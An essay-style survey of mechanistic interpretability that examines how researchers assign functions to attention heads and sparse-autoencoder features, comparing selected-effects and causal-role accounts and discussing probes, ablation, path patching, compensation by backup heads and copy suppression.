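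If training counts as selection, then on the selected-effects account the idle head has the function of promoting "the" after "of", although it contributes nothing now, and the plural feature has no function, whatever it does to the output. On the causal-role account, the head has no function because it contributes to no capacity of the finished model, while the feature has one relative to the model's preference for plurals.

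Under some versions of the selected-effects account, too, the idle head would have no function. Peter Godfrey-Smith argued in 1994 that a trait's function depends on the recent selection that has kept it in place, so a vestigial organ eventually loses its old function. How this applies to the head may depend on how developers train the model. Many use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. A head that no longer lowers the loss then tends to fade, so one that stays strong is probably still contributing. Without weight decay, an idle head can survive simply because nothing changes it, which is closer to the case of the leaking hose.

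On the selected-effects account, a label can therefore be true without describing what the component does now. "Promotes 'the' after 'of'" would correctly describe the function the idle head was selected for during training, but a reader relying on that label would wrongly expect ablating the head to make "the" less likely. The label on the plural feature doesn't describe a selected function, but it is a better guide to the finished model's behaviour.

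### New training, new functions

Most language models go through several stages of training. Pre-training teaches them to predict the next token in a large body of text. In fine-tuning, developers train them further, for example on sample answers to instructions. They often add reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which makes the models more likely to give answers that people rate highly.

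Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) argue in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* that these later stages give a model new functions. They compare models to Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers started to optimise it for play by adding colours and moulds. WD-40's makers designed it to displace water, but many people use it as a lubricant. Grzankowski and colleagues hold that it is still only a water displacer, because there is little evidence that the makers have changed the basic formula to suit that other use.

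This argument is about whole models, but applied to components, it implies that fine-tuning can change a head's function. For example, an induction head that predicts repeated text might also help an assistant quote a user's own words. If fine-tuning changed the head so that it quotes better, quoting is its new function. If the head's weights hardly moved, quoting is just something people can use it for.

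Grzankowski and colleagues also note a formal similarity between evolution and reinforcement learning. In a simple learning model, the learner picks a response at random and gives it more weight if it succeeds. The same process describes natural selection if each weight is treated as a response's share of a population. But the members of this population are responses, so the similarity doesn't show that heads compete. The comparison also fits pre-training poorly, because pre-training raises the probability of the word that actually came next without first picking a word at random.

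In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that fine-tuning can select a model's internal states for carrying information about the world, and that carrying this information then becomes the states' function. In their hypothetical example, developers tune a model on pairs of answers to make the more truthful answer in each pair more likely. In a 2026 post on the Brains Blog, they add that states which help the model give true answers persist through fine-tuning because the information those states carry matters for success.

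A state can persist through fine-tuning for reasons other than its usefulness. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that the tuning method in their example also limits how far the model moves from its original behaviour. Many components would probably remain largely unchanged under such tuning whether they helped or not. To show that fine-tuning gave a feature its function, researchers would need evidence that the feature would have weakened or changed if it hadn't helped.

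They also argue, more tentatively, that pre-training can give internal states functions that concern more than text. People can describe one situation in many ways, so a model can often predict text more efficiently by keeping track of the situation than by memorising sentences. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small model trained only to predict moves in the board game Othello. It developed directions in its activations that correspond to whether a square holds the current player's piece, the opponent's piece or nothing. When researchers flipped a piece from "yours" to "mine" in the activations, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

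The experiment is good evidence that these directions have a causal role in the finished model. It doesn't show how the model acquired them, though a model trained only on moves probably did so because they helped it predict moves. Coelho Mollo and Millière call it "less clear" whether models undergo the relevant kind of selection. They suggest that models do so at least as much as other artefacts, because developers make many design choices. That may be true of models and architectures, but developers don't choose between individual heads.

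### What training selects a feature for

Even if training gives a feature a function, the label may name the wrong one. Suppose that fine-tuning on truthful answers strengthens a feature, and researchers label it "true statement". On Coelho Mollo and Millière's view, the label may well be right. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, casts doubt on whether current models meet the requirement of a selection history. It concludes that, after pre-training, features represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs. If so, "what people believe" would be a better label than "true statement".

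Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, replies to Coelho Mollo and Millière. He argues that theories deriving representation from selected functions became credible through their application to animals without language, which evolution selected for tasks such as feeding and fleeing. Language models are selected for producing adequate language, and he thinks their selection history is connected to the world only through human raters. If so, the function of the "true statement" feature would be closer to getting raters' approval.

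Researchers can partly test these labels by asking the model questions on which most raters hold the same false belief. A feature that tracks truth should be active on the correct answer, while one that tracks approval should be active on the popular answer. The result would be better evidence about the label than about the training history, because it would show only what the feature does now.

In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory considers the simpler case of word embeddings, the vectors that a network learns for words. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. His account is consumer-based, meaning that what a vector represents depends on the processes that use it. He concludes that the vectors describe facts about the contexts in which words appear. He also separates the content of a whole embedding from the contents of its features, so a correct label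 for the vector wouldn't tell researchers how to label the directions within it. On this approach, researchers can't determine a component's role from the inputs that activate it alone, because they also need to know what later parts of the network do with its output.

### Following a model through training

Claims about a component's history need evidence from training, such as checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals. Olsson and colleagues used checkpoints to show that induction heads form in a short period early in training, just as the model becomes much better at using its context. The timing fits the idea that the heads exist because they lower the loss, but something else that changed in the same period could explain both the heads and the improvement. In *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, Dalla Riva (2026)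 treats small language models as "laboratory organisms" for developing a theory of how representations are selected.

Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, compared eight checkpoints from each of seven language models. At six layers of every checkpoint, they used four mathematical methods to break the activations down into a set of directions. They fitted a mask that gives each direction a value between 0, which removes it, and 1, which keeps it in full. The fitting penalised large masks, so a direction had to be useful to be kept. Finally, they rebuilt the activations from the masked directions, put them back into the model and measured how its predictions changed on new text.

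Each of the four masks had a different target, which determined what counted as useful. The first had to reproduce the original activations as closely as possible. The second, the downstream mask, had to preserve the predictions that the rest of the network makes from those activations. The third targeted what a simple added translator could read from the activations, and the fourth targeted reconstruction of the final checkpoint's activations.

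The reconstruction mask typically kept 73.0% of the available directions, counting partly kept ones as fractions, and the downstream mask kept 6.6%. Predictions changed little in either case, with accuracy falling by 0.37 percentage points under the reconstruction mask and 0.80 under the downstream mask. But the downstream mask reproduced the activations very poorly. Its reconstruction error was 0.959, compared with 0.215 for the reconstruction mask, on a scale where 1 is the error from replacing every activation with the average.

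These results are compatible because later layers don't respond equally to every direction. For small errors, Bernas and colleagues derive

$$\text{change in predictions} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bar\lambda\,R$$

where $R$ is the squared size of the reconstruction error and $\bar\lambda$ measures how sensitive the later layers are to errors in those directions. A large error does little harm where the sensitivity is low. They didn't measure the sensitivity in full, and they present this as an intuition about their results. Still, the results are a warning against labelling the most prominent patterns in a model's activations on the assumption that the model relies on them.

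The study also comes close to measuring selection pressure. For each direction, the researchers calculated $g$, defined above as the effect on the loss of turning that direction up slightly. The directions that the downstream mask mostly kept made up 7.3% of those available but 75% of a score based on the square of $g$'s average. So the loss tends to push consistently on the directions that matter for predictions. But Bernas and colleagues caution that the score measures sensitivity at one checkpoint, not a change that training made. It can also miss components that the model needs, because $g$ averages close to zero once a component has reached its best strength.

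The data show that a small set of directions is enough to preserve the predictions at a given checkpoint, though other sets might also be enough. The study doesn't follow individual directions from one checkpoint to the next, so it can't show when a particular direction became useful. The models also didn't share a common course of development. As training went on, the masks disturbed predictions more in the three Pythia models and less in EuroBERT-210M.

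To find out why a component is there, researchers would have to intervene in training. They could cancel a head's output for part of training, or train the model on text without repeated passages, and check whether the head still forms. If induction heads formed just as readily without repeated passages, predicting repeated text could not be the reason they are there.

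## Roles inferred from what activates a component

Retraining a model to study one component is slow and expensive, so researchers usually start from the finished model. They run it on a large amount of text, note which inputs activate a component, and name the component after what those inputs have in common.

### Labels from the strongest activations

This method works best on components that respond to one thing at a time, and neurons often don't. Many researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites a model's activations. For an activation vector $x$, it computes

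$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first step turns $x$ into a much longer list of numbers, $a$, almost all of them zero. The second step rebuilds $x$ as a weighted sum of the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$, using the numbers in $a$ as weights. Each column is a direction in the model's activations and is treated as one feature, and the matching number in $a$ is how active that feature is.

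An SAE often has tens of thousands of features, too many for people to label. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual automated procedure. Researchers record a feature's activation across a large dataset and select the passages where it is highest, often with a few where it is weaker. They then give these passages to a language model, which generates a description. For example, one feature in Google's Gemma 2 is most active on "primary" in several spellings, so its description might be "the word 'primary'".

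The next step is to score the description. In 2023, Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to describe neurons in the older GPT-2. They then had a language model guess from each description how active the neuron would be on every token, and correlated the guesses with the real activations. This takes a lot of computation. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes two tests that take less. In "detection", a language model reads the description and picks out the passages that should activate the feature. In "fuzzing", researchers mark some words in each passage, and the language model picks the passages where the marked words are the ones that should activate the feature.

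Gur-Arieh and colleagues test a feature's description by having a language model write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The description passes if the average activation is higher on the first five. Because the sentences are new, a pass is some evidence that the description matches what activates the feature. But even a tiny difference is enough to pass, and none of these tests measures how the feature affects the model's output.

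### Labels from attention patterns

With attention heads, researchers can also look at where a head attends. In 2021, Pande, Budhraja and colleagues, in *The heads hypothesis*, did this for BERT, an early transformer that reads a whole passage at once. They tested its 144 heads for four roles:

- local heads attend to tokens within about two places of the current one;
- syntactic heads attend to grammatically related words, such as a verb's subject;
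- block heads attend to tokens in the same sentence;
- delimiter heads attend to the special markers that open the input and separate its sentences.

For each role, they compared a head's average attention to the target tokens with its average attention to all tokens. If a share $A$ of the head's attention goes to $m$ target tokens in an input of $n$ tokens, the score is

$$\beta = \frac{A/m}{1/n}$$

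A head that attends equally to all tokens scores 1. In a 20-token input, a head that puts 75% of its attention on the five nearest tokens scores 3.

Pande and colleagues fine-tuned BERT separately for four tasks and used 1,000 inputs from each. They assigned a role to a head if its mean score was significantly above 3 at the 5% level. They tested each role independently, so a head could have several roles or none, whereas earlier studies typically gave each head a single role.

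On average across the tasks, 73.4% of heads qualified as delimiter heads and 9.4% qualified for no role. When the four roles were divided into nine narrower ones, a single head qualified for eight of them on one task. Heads could also have different roles on different tasks.

On average, 70.9% of the syntactic heads were also local heads, with a range from 42.1% to 88.8% across tasks. Pande and colleagues explain that grammatically related words are often close together. In "the cat sleeps", a head that links subjects to verbs and a head that attends to the next word would both link "cat" to "sleeps". In "the cat that my sister feeds sleeps", only the first should do so. Until someone tests a head on sentences like this, there isn't enough evidence to call it "syntactic".

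Few of the statistical test's results were close enough for luck to matter much. Testing 144 heads for four roles takes 576 tests per task, so up to about 29 could pass by luck at the 5% level, but only 1.8% of the p-values fell between 0.05 and 0.95. The test is less useful when a head behaves unevenly across inputs. It uses the mean score, so a head that scores very high on a minority of inputs can still pass, even though Pande and colleagues criticise earlier work for relying on averages that a few unusual inputs had inflated.

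### Labels from probes

Researchers have also used probes to give attention heads more ambitious labels. In *Investigating the Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) searched models that take both images and text for heads responsible for eight functions from cognitive science, including low-level visual reception, maths reasoning, inference and decision-making. Researchers also use probes to test whether a model already represents a rhyme it has not yet written.

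Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 split questions into simpler subquestions and assign each subquestion a function, and human annotators checked the results. This left 1,409 questions and 5,744 subquestions. For every head and function, they trained a probe on the head's output to recognise when the model was correctly answering a subquestion of that type. They considered a head more important for a function if its probe was more accurate on new questions.

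In one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 18% of the "cognitive heads" had more than one function. That may sound like a lot of overlap. But Jiang and colleagues generally count the top 10% of heads for each function as its cognitive heads, and if that rule is behind the 18%, random selection would produce more overlap. Suppose someone picked 10% of the heads at random for each of the eight functions. Among the heads picked at least once, the share picked more than once would be about

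$$\frac{1 - 0.9^8 - 8(0.1)(0.9^7)}{1 - 0.9^8} \approx 33\%$$

On that assumption, the 18% is evidence that the heads are somewhat specialised, but it doesn't show that they specialise in the functions they are named after. A head that responds to numerals could help a probe recognise maths subquestions, because their answers often contain numbers. Jiang and colleagues checked that the subquestions for different functions didn't differ systematically in phrasing or length, but they recorded the activations on the answers, which could still have differed. They also gave each probe the average output of all heads in the same layer, so some of a probe's accuracy may come from other heads.

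Jiang and colleagues then nearly switched off the heads they had labelled, by multiplying their outputs by a small number such as 0.001. On a set of visual arithmetic questions, suppressing the maths heads reduced the score of Qwen2.5-VL-3B from 94% to 0%. On questions about images that require outside knowledge, suppressing the heads for high-level visual reception reduced the same model's score from 54% to 7%, but the larger Qwen2.5-VL-7B stayed at 55%, even though the same procedure had given its heads the same label. This result does not fit their report of a significant drop across all models.

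### What activates a feature and what it causes

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, increased a Gemma 2 feature that is active on the word "primary". A moderate increase had no clear effect on the text. A large one made the model write "school" repeatedly, as if the previous word had been "primary", rather than write about primary things. The next word after "primary" is rarely "primary" again, so the feature is more useful for predicting words such as "school".

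Arad and colleagues measure the two sides of a feature separately. They first multiply the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final vector into logits. This gives a list of the 20 tokens that the feature would promote most if it acted directly on the output. A feature's input score is the share of its top activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they give the model the words "In my experience," and increase the feature strongly. They take the token on the list that the model ranks highest and calculate

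$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

where $r$ is the token's rank, $p$ its probability and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary. The output score is the rise in $P$ that the intervention causes.

The "primary" feature has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Another feature, which promotes "hair", has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Increasing it by the right amount produced the text "a girl in the crowd, her hair a mess". Across 6,800 features in two sizes of Gemma 2, features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while features in the last third tended to have input scores near zero and high output scores. Few features scored high on both.

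A low output score means only that a feature doesn't promote the tokens the score is based on, so a label based on those tokens would be a poor guide to steering. The feature can still affect the output in other ways. The "primary" feature, for example, promoted "school", which was not among the tokens used for its score. A feature in an early layer can also affect the output through later components, which may turn its signal into something quite different.

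This matters in practice because people often choose features for steering by reading their labels. AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, gave SAE features average scores of 0.191 and 0.140 at two layers of Gemma 2 9B. Arad and colleagues kept only features with output scores of at least 0.1, and the averages rose to 0.546 and 0.470. Their own rerun without the filter scored 0.293 and 0.387, so the filter improved the results by a factor of about 1.9 at one layer and 1.2 at the other, less than the nearly threefold improvement they describe. The filter also removed the concepts whose features failed the test, which makes the remaining set easier. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise reports that choosing the features whose activations correlate best with a behaviour is not the best way to steer it.

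Gur-Arieh and colleagues show that a description of a feature can include both what activates the feature and how it affects the model's output. One of their features is active on text about business competition and makes the model write about war. Either fact alone would give a misleading label, but together they suggest that the feature helps produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

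They compared the usual descriptions with two kinds based on outputs. The first uses a list of promoted tokens like the one above. The second uses the tokens whose logits change most when the feature is increased on random text. To test whether a description matched the feature's effect on output, they showed a language model three sets of text and asked it to choose the one that fit the description. The model containing the feature had written one set with that feature increased and the other two with random features increased, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

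Descriptions based on inputs usually predicted activation better, and descriptions based on outputs matched the generated text better, often by wide margins. Combining the two generally gave the best results on both tests. But even the best descriptions matched the right text only about 66% of the time for features in the residual stream, and 45% to 50% for features in MLP layers. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this test fairly noisy, so some of the failures may come from the test rather than the labels.

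### Random networks and unfamiliar data

If researchers can label an untrained network as easily as a trained one, high label scores are weak evidence of what training produced. Heap and colleagues tested this on the Pythia language models, with sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They made versions with random parameters, trained SAEs on the activations of every version, and used the same automated method to describe the features and score the descriptions by fuzzing.

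In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The difference was larger in small models, and earlier work on one-layer transformers had also found that such scores could be used to distinguish trained from random networks. Heap and colleagues also tested the trained model with a new random vector for each occurrence of a word, and scores fell nearly to chance. In the networks with random parameters, a given word always enters as the same vector, and the layers may preserve enough of this regularity for an SAE to find a feature that is active on that word.

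A label on one of these features can still be correct. If a feature in a random network is active on "cat" and nothing else, "active on 'cat'" describes it accurately and will predict its activation on new text. But the feature has no causal-role function in predicting text, because the network can't predict text, and it has no function from training, because the network wasn't trained. The failed control therefore shows that a high average score isn't evidence that the labels name anything the model learned to do, and Heap and colleagues draw a similar conclusion. It doesn't show that labels on trained models are false.

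Features in random networks tended to be active on only one or a few distinct tokens, whereas features in the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. The average scores did not reflect this difference, because a feature described as "active on 'cat'" counts the same as a more abstract feature if the descriptions predict activation equally well.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite work on BERT by Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) as showing that different datasets can lead to inconsistent descriptions of the same feature. A label that fits one dataset but not another may describe what the first dataset happens to contain. It might still be useful for that dataset, but it doesn't describe the component in general.

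Researchers call a feature "dead" when no input in a dataset activates it, but this label can be wrong. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took features labelled dead in Gemma 2 and wrote new inputs based on the tokens each feature promotes or suppresses. These inputs activated 62% of the residual-stream features and 9.1% of the MLP features. Most of the successful inputs were a single token after the marker that opens a text. The features can therefore be active, but such inputs are unusual, so the features may still do nothing in ordinary text.

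### Agents that propose and test labels

A language model can also run experiments to test the descriptions it writes. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, built a system in which a language model writes and runs code to investigate a circuit. They tested it on 84 small circuits with 163 components whose roles they already knew from how other researchers had built the networks.

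The agent first observes a component's activity, then proposes a role, and then designs an intervention to test the proposal. If the result counts against it, the agent proposes another, up to three times. Only after investigating every component does it see the fixed list of five roles:

- an indicator detects a property of one input;
- an aggregator summarises information from several positions;
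- a router copies information from one position to another;
- a mapper transforms the information at one position;
- a combiner merges two or more signals.

One circuit calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". The agent noticed that an MLP's output was very different on "x" than on other tokens, and suggested that the MLP detected "x". The agent then replaced the MLP's output on "x" with its output on another token, and vice versa. Each time, the model's answers changed almost exactly as they would if the token itself had changed. The agent correctly labelled the MLP an indicator.

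Khan and colleagues tried four language models as the agent. The table also gives their results both without the validation step and for a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama 3 8B, a conventionally trained model.

| Language model | Correct role | Correct role without validation | Description quality (0 to 1) | Correct descriptions in Llama (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 70% | 0.46 | 6 |
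| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 73% | 0.58 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 69% | 0.59 | 1 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 67% | 68% | 0.25 | not tested |

The role scores are less impressive when compared with simple guessing. In this benchmark, aggregators and routers are always attention heads, and the other three roles always belong to MLPs. Someone who called every head an aggregator and every MLP a mapper would be right for 104 of the 163 components, or 64%, without looking at any activations. Qwen's 67% is therefore weak evidence that it discovered anything about the components, though some of its labels may rest on sound experiments. The other three models did clearly better than the guesser would. Their descriptions were weaker than their role labels, which suggests that choosing the right general role is easier than saying what a component does in a particular task.

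Validation improved the role labels by 4 to 7 percentage points for the three stronger models. It didn't help Qwen, whose validation plans human raters judged the least sound. Some experiments also failed before testing anything. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but only about half of its code ran without errors.

Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without requiring these steps. It ran a causal intervention in 15 cases, relied on observation alone in 12, and worked out the task from the examples without loading the model in 4. It still identified the circuits' overall tasks as often as the structured system did, so identifying a task correctly did not show that the agent had tested what the components do.

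The Llama circuit showed the difference between observation and causation especially clearly, because some components' activity seemed to point to the answer but intervening on them had little effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro often took this kind of activity as evidence that a component helped produce the answer, and human raters judged seven of its ten descriptions wrong.

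## Roles tested by removing or changing a component

A component's activity can be misleading, as it was in the Llama circuit, so researchers also remove or change components to find out what they contribute. Neuroscientists do the same with parts of the brain. *Function Ascription Practices in Circuit Interventions* (Mace, 2025) examines how they infer a part's function from the results.

### Interventions in the brain

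Mace's main example is the dentate gyrus, part of the brain's hippocampus. In one set of experiments, researchers marked the dentate gyrus cells that were active while mice explored a new place. They then reactivated those cells while shocking the mice somewhere else. When the mice returned to the first place, where they had not been shocked, they froze in fear. The researchers concluded that the cells stored a memory of the place.

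Mace points out that this conclusion relied on earlier research. The team had looked in the dentate gyrus because others had already reported stored memories there. By her count, at least six proposed functions fit the result. For example, the cells might store the memory, or they might only hold an index to a memory stored in the cortex, and those two proposals are incompatible.

She contrasts such appeals to background research with subtractive analysis, in which researchers take a few possible functions and vary the experiment until each would produce a different result. For example, in 2017 Bernier and colleagues switched off the dentate gyrus in mice either while the mice learned to fear a place or while they remembered it, to separate the two processes. They also let some mice see a similar but harmless place beforehand. The pattern of freezing suggested that the dentate gyrus helps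 mice tell similar places apart, a narrower role than recall in general.

Two problems weaken both practices. Neuroscientists can't hold the rest of the brain fixed while they change one part, so the behaviour they measure also reflects what other parts did. Researchers also have to choose the candidate functions from past work and their own interests, because no experiment provides a list, and several candidates often remain after testing. Mace thinks subtractive analysis does better because it at least tests candidates against each other. She is undecided whether current ascriptions are warranted, and recommends more varied experiments.

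Patching resembles subtractive analysis because the researcher changes one property of the input and keeps the rest the same. Ablation resembles it only if someone has worked out what results to expect under each rival label. If a researcher removes a head, sees the model get worse at a task and names the head after that task, the experiment is closer to the memory experiment.

Limited control is much less of a problem in a neural network, because researchers can read every activation and set any of them to a chosen value. But they still have too few constraints on which functions a component might have.

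### A circuit for finishing a sentence

In the best-known case, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They measured performance by the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them.

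A model could solve the task with a simple procedure that finds the names, discards any that occurs twice, and outputs the one that is left. Wang and colleagues claim that 26 attention heads in seven classes do roughly this. They traced the circuit backwards from the output with a method they call path patching. They ran the model on a version of the sentence with three unrelated names, took one head's output from that run, and inserted it into the original run only along a chosen route. The route might lead straight to the logits or into the queries of particular later heads. This separates a head's direct effect on the answer from its effect through other heads.

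| Class | What the heads are said to do | Main evidence from interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output | Patching their direct route to the logits greatly reduces the logit difference |
| S-inhibition heads | Turn the name movers' attention away from the repeated name | Patching their route to the name movers' queries makes the name movers attend more to the first "John" |
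| Duplicate token heads | Signal that a name has occurred before, and where | Patching their route to the S-inhibition heads' values reduces the logit difference |
| Induction heads | Send the same signal by a different mechanism | The same patch has a similar effect |
| Previous token heads | Copy information about a word to the next position | Patching their route to the induction heads' keys changes the logit difference |
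| Negative name movers | Lower the logit of the name they attend to | Patching their direct route to the logits increases the logit difference |
| Backup name movers | Copy the name if the name movers are missing | They affect the logits strongly once the name movers are gone |

Path patching shows that the three name movers matter to the answer, but not that they copy names. To test copying, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would write if it attended only to a given name, then checked whether that name was among the five tokens the head promoted most. The name was in the top five in over 95% of cases for the name movers, compared with under 20% for an average head. The test used only names, so the result would also fit the label "token copier".

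Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads ("S" stands for the subject, John) steer the name movers' attention away from "John", mostly by passing on the position of the first "John" and to a lesser extent the name itself. The label is easy to misread as describing a more direct effect. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) describes the heads as suppressing the wrong name, and an answer from GPT-5 printed in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes them as suppressing that name's logit. If someone fixed the name movers' attention and then removed the S-inhibition heads, "John" should become more likely on GPT-5's reading but hardly change on the original one.

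Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model finds the answer by discarding repeated names, repeating the correct answer, "Mary", should cause errors. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle, the model gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%, so adding a sentence was not enough to cause the errors. This is good evidence for the overall procedure, because nobody had used such sentences to choose the labels, but weaker evidence for individual heads. The S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the original analysis didn't cover.

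### When other components compensate

To check that they had found every name mover, Wang and colleagues removed all three at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had begun to copy the name, and the researchers called the eight strongest of them backup name movers. Before the removal, four of these heads had resembled weaker name movers, two had copied both names equally, and the other two had favoured "John".

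Wang and colleagues suspected that the compensation in GPT-2 came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so favors redundancy. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. Compensation therefore doesn't require dropout, though dropout may still contribute to it in GPT-2.

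They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts, and measured how much each later layer contributed to the logit of the model's top answer. After they disabled an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's logit, lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit.

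Suppose head A provides most of the support for "Mary", head B can provide it if A doesn't, and component C reduces the lead of whichever answer is ahead. The table gives invented numbers for what each adds to the logit difference.

| | Model intact | A removed |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | 3.0 | 0 |
| Head B | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Component C | −1.0 | −0.3 |
| Everything else | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Total | 3.7 | 3.2 |

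Removing A lowers the total by only 0.5, or 14%, although A supplied 3.0 of the original 3.7. A researcher who looked only at the total would conclude that A hardly matters. The change in the total is what McGrath and colleagues call the total effect, and it is the sum of two parts:

$$\underbrace{-0.5}_{\text{total effect}} = \underbrace{-3.0}_{\text{direct effect}} + \underbrace{2.5}_{\text{compensation}}$$

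The researcher can measure A's direct effect by removing A while holding B and C at their original values, which lowers the total to 0.7. Removing A and B together would also reveal the problem, but only a researcher who already suspected B would have reason to try it. But measuring only the direct effect misses heads that act through other heads, such as the S-inhibition heads.

Which effect matters depends on the purpose of the test. *HydraHead* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used patching to find the heads that a model most needs for retrieving information from long texts, then kept full attention for those heads and gave the rest a form that takes less computation. An engineer making such a change wants to know how well the model will work afterwards, so the measured effect should include any compensation by other components. Someone who wants to know what a head does in the intact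 model has to separate that compensation from the head's own effect.

The label "backup" also implies that a head exists to stand in for others when they fail, which the experiments don't show. McGrath and colleagues point out that a model in ordinary use never loses a layer, so the spare capacity looks like a waste of parameters. They speculate that training sometimes damages components by accident and so favours networks that can compensate. If so, standing in for others could count as these heads' function on the selected-effects account. Otherwise, compensation may only be something they happen to do when researchers interfere.

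### From "negative name mover" to "copy suppression"

The two negative name movers lowered the logit of the right answer, which was puzzling. Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads make the model's predictions less confident because a confident mistake incurs a high loss in training. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied one of the two, head 7 in layer 10, on ordinary web text and proposed a more general role.

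McDougall and colleagues illustrate what they call copy suppression with the phrase "All's fair in love and". Earlier parts of the model predict "love" again because it has just appeared. The head attends back to "love" in the text and lowers that word's logit, which leaves more probability for "war". On the sentence about Mary and John, the name movers predict "Mary", which is already in the text, so the head suppresses it. The old label described the head correctly on that task but made it sound specific to names.

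To test the new label, the researchers sampled the predictions that the head affected most and found that 80% fit the description. They also used the head's weights to calculate how it would treat each token in the vocabulary. For 84.7% of tokens, attending to the token would make it one of the ten that the head suppressed most.

Their main test was an ablation that removed everything the head does except copy suppression. It kept the head's output only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part that lowered the logit of the token in question. They then measured how far the model's predictions moved from the originals, using a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions (KL divergence). If $D_{\text{kept}}$ is the average distance when only copy suppression remains and $D_{\text{removed}}$ the distance when the head's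 direct contribution is replaced with an average, the share explained is

$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{kept}}}{D_{\text{removed}}} = 76.9\%$$

With the stripped-down head, the predictions were 76.9% closer to the originals than with no head at all. This figure isn't the share of occasions on which the head suppresses a copy. It rose to 88.1% where the head mattered most. The stripped-down version still used the head's real attention weights. McDougall and colleagues say they can't explain exactly when, or how strongly, the head acts.

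Copy suppression also accounts for some of the compensation in the previous example. Once the name movers are gone, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so the negative heads suppress it less. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the compensation on this task to the two negative heads. Component C in the invented example works the same way, so "backup" would be a poor name for it even though it partly makes up for the loss of A.

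McDougall and colleagues don't know why training produces such heads. The heads may reduce overconfidence, or correct for earlier components that copy too readily. Removing head 7's direct contribution turned the model from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident, but the researchers warn that this could be incidental. The label describes what the head does, but showing what function it was selected for would require the kind of evidence from training discussed earlier.

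### Writers and cancellers

Some heads carry information about which task the model should perform. For example, if a prompt gives several words with their opposites, researchers can average the outputs of these heads into a "function vector" and insert it elsewhere to make the model produce opposites. Han-yu Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, found that some of these heads work against the task.

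The study used three Pythia models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters and two families of rules. Each prompt gave four pairs of numbers labelled A or B, and the model had to label a fifth. In one example the rule was A if the numbers add up to more than 7:

3,5,A 1,2,B 4,5,A 2,3,B 6,3,

Han-yu Wang first looked for heads whose contribution depended on the labels in the examples. Wang then used pairs of prompts with the same final question but different rules, and patched each head's direct route to the answer. Heads counted as writers if they moved the answer towards the correct label by at least 5% of the difference between the two prompts, and as cancellers if they moved it away by at least that much. Across the six combinations of model and rule family, this gave 54 writers and 27 cancellers, counting a head twice if it qualified under both families.

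The role labels were then tested on 500 new prompts per combination, using the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the wrong one. Setting the cancellers' outputs to zero raised this difference by 0.13 to 0.29 in all six cases, and accuracy rose by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. These effects are modest, since a change of 0.29 multiplies the odds of the correct label by about 1.3. Setting the writers' outputs to zero lowered the difference by 0.25 to 0.99. The models were also poor at the task before any outputs were set to zero, with 55% to 61% accuracy.

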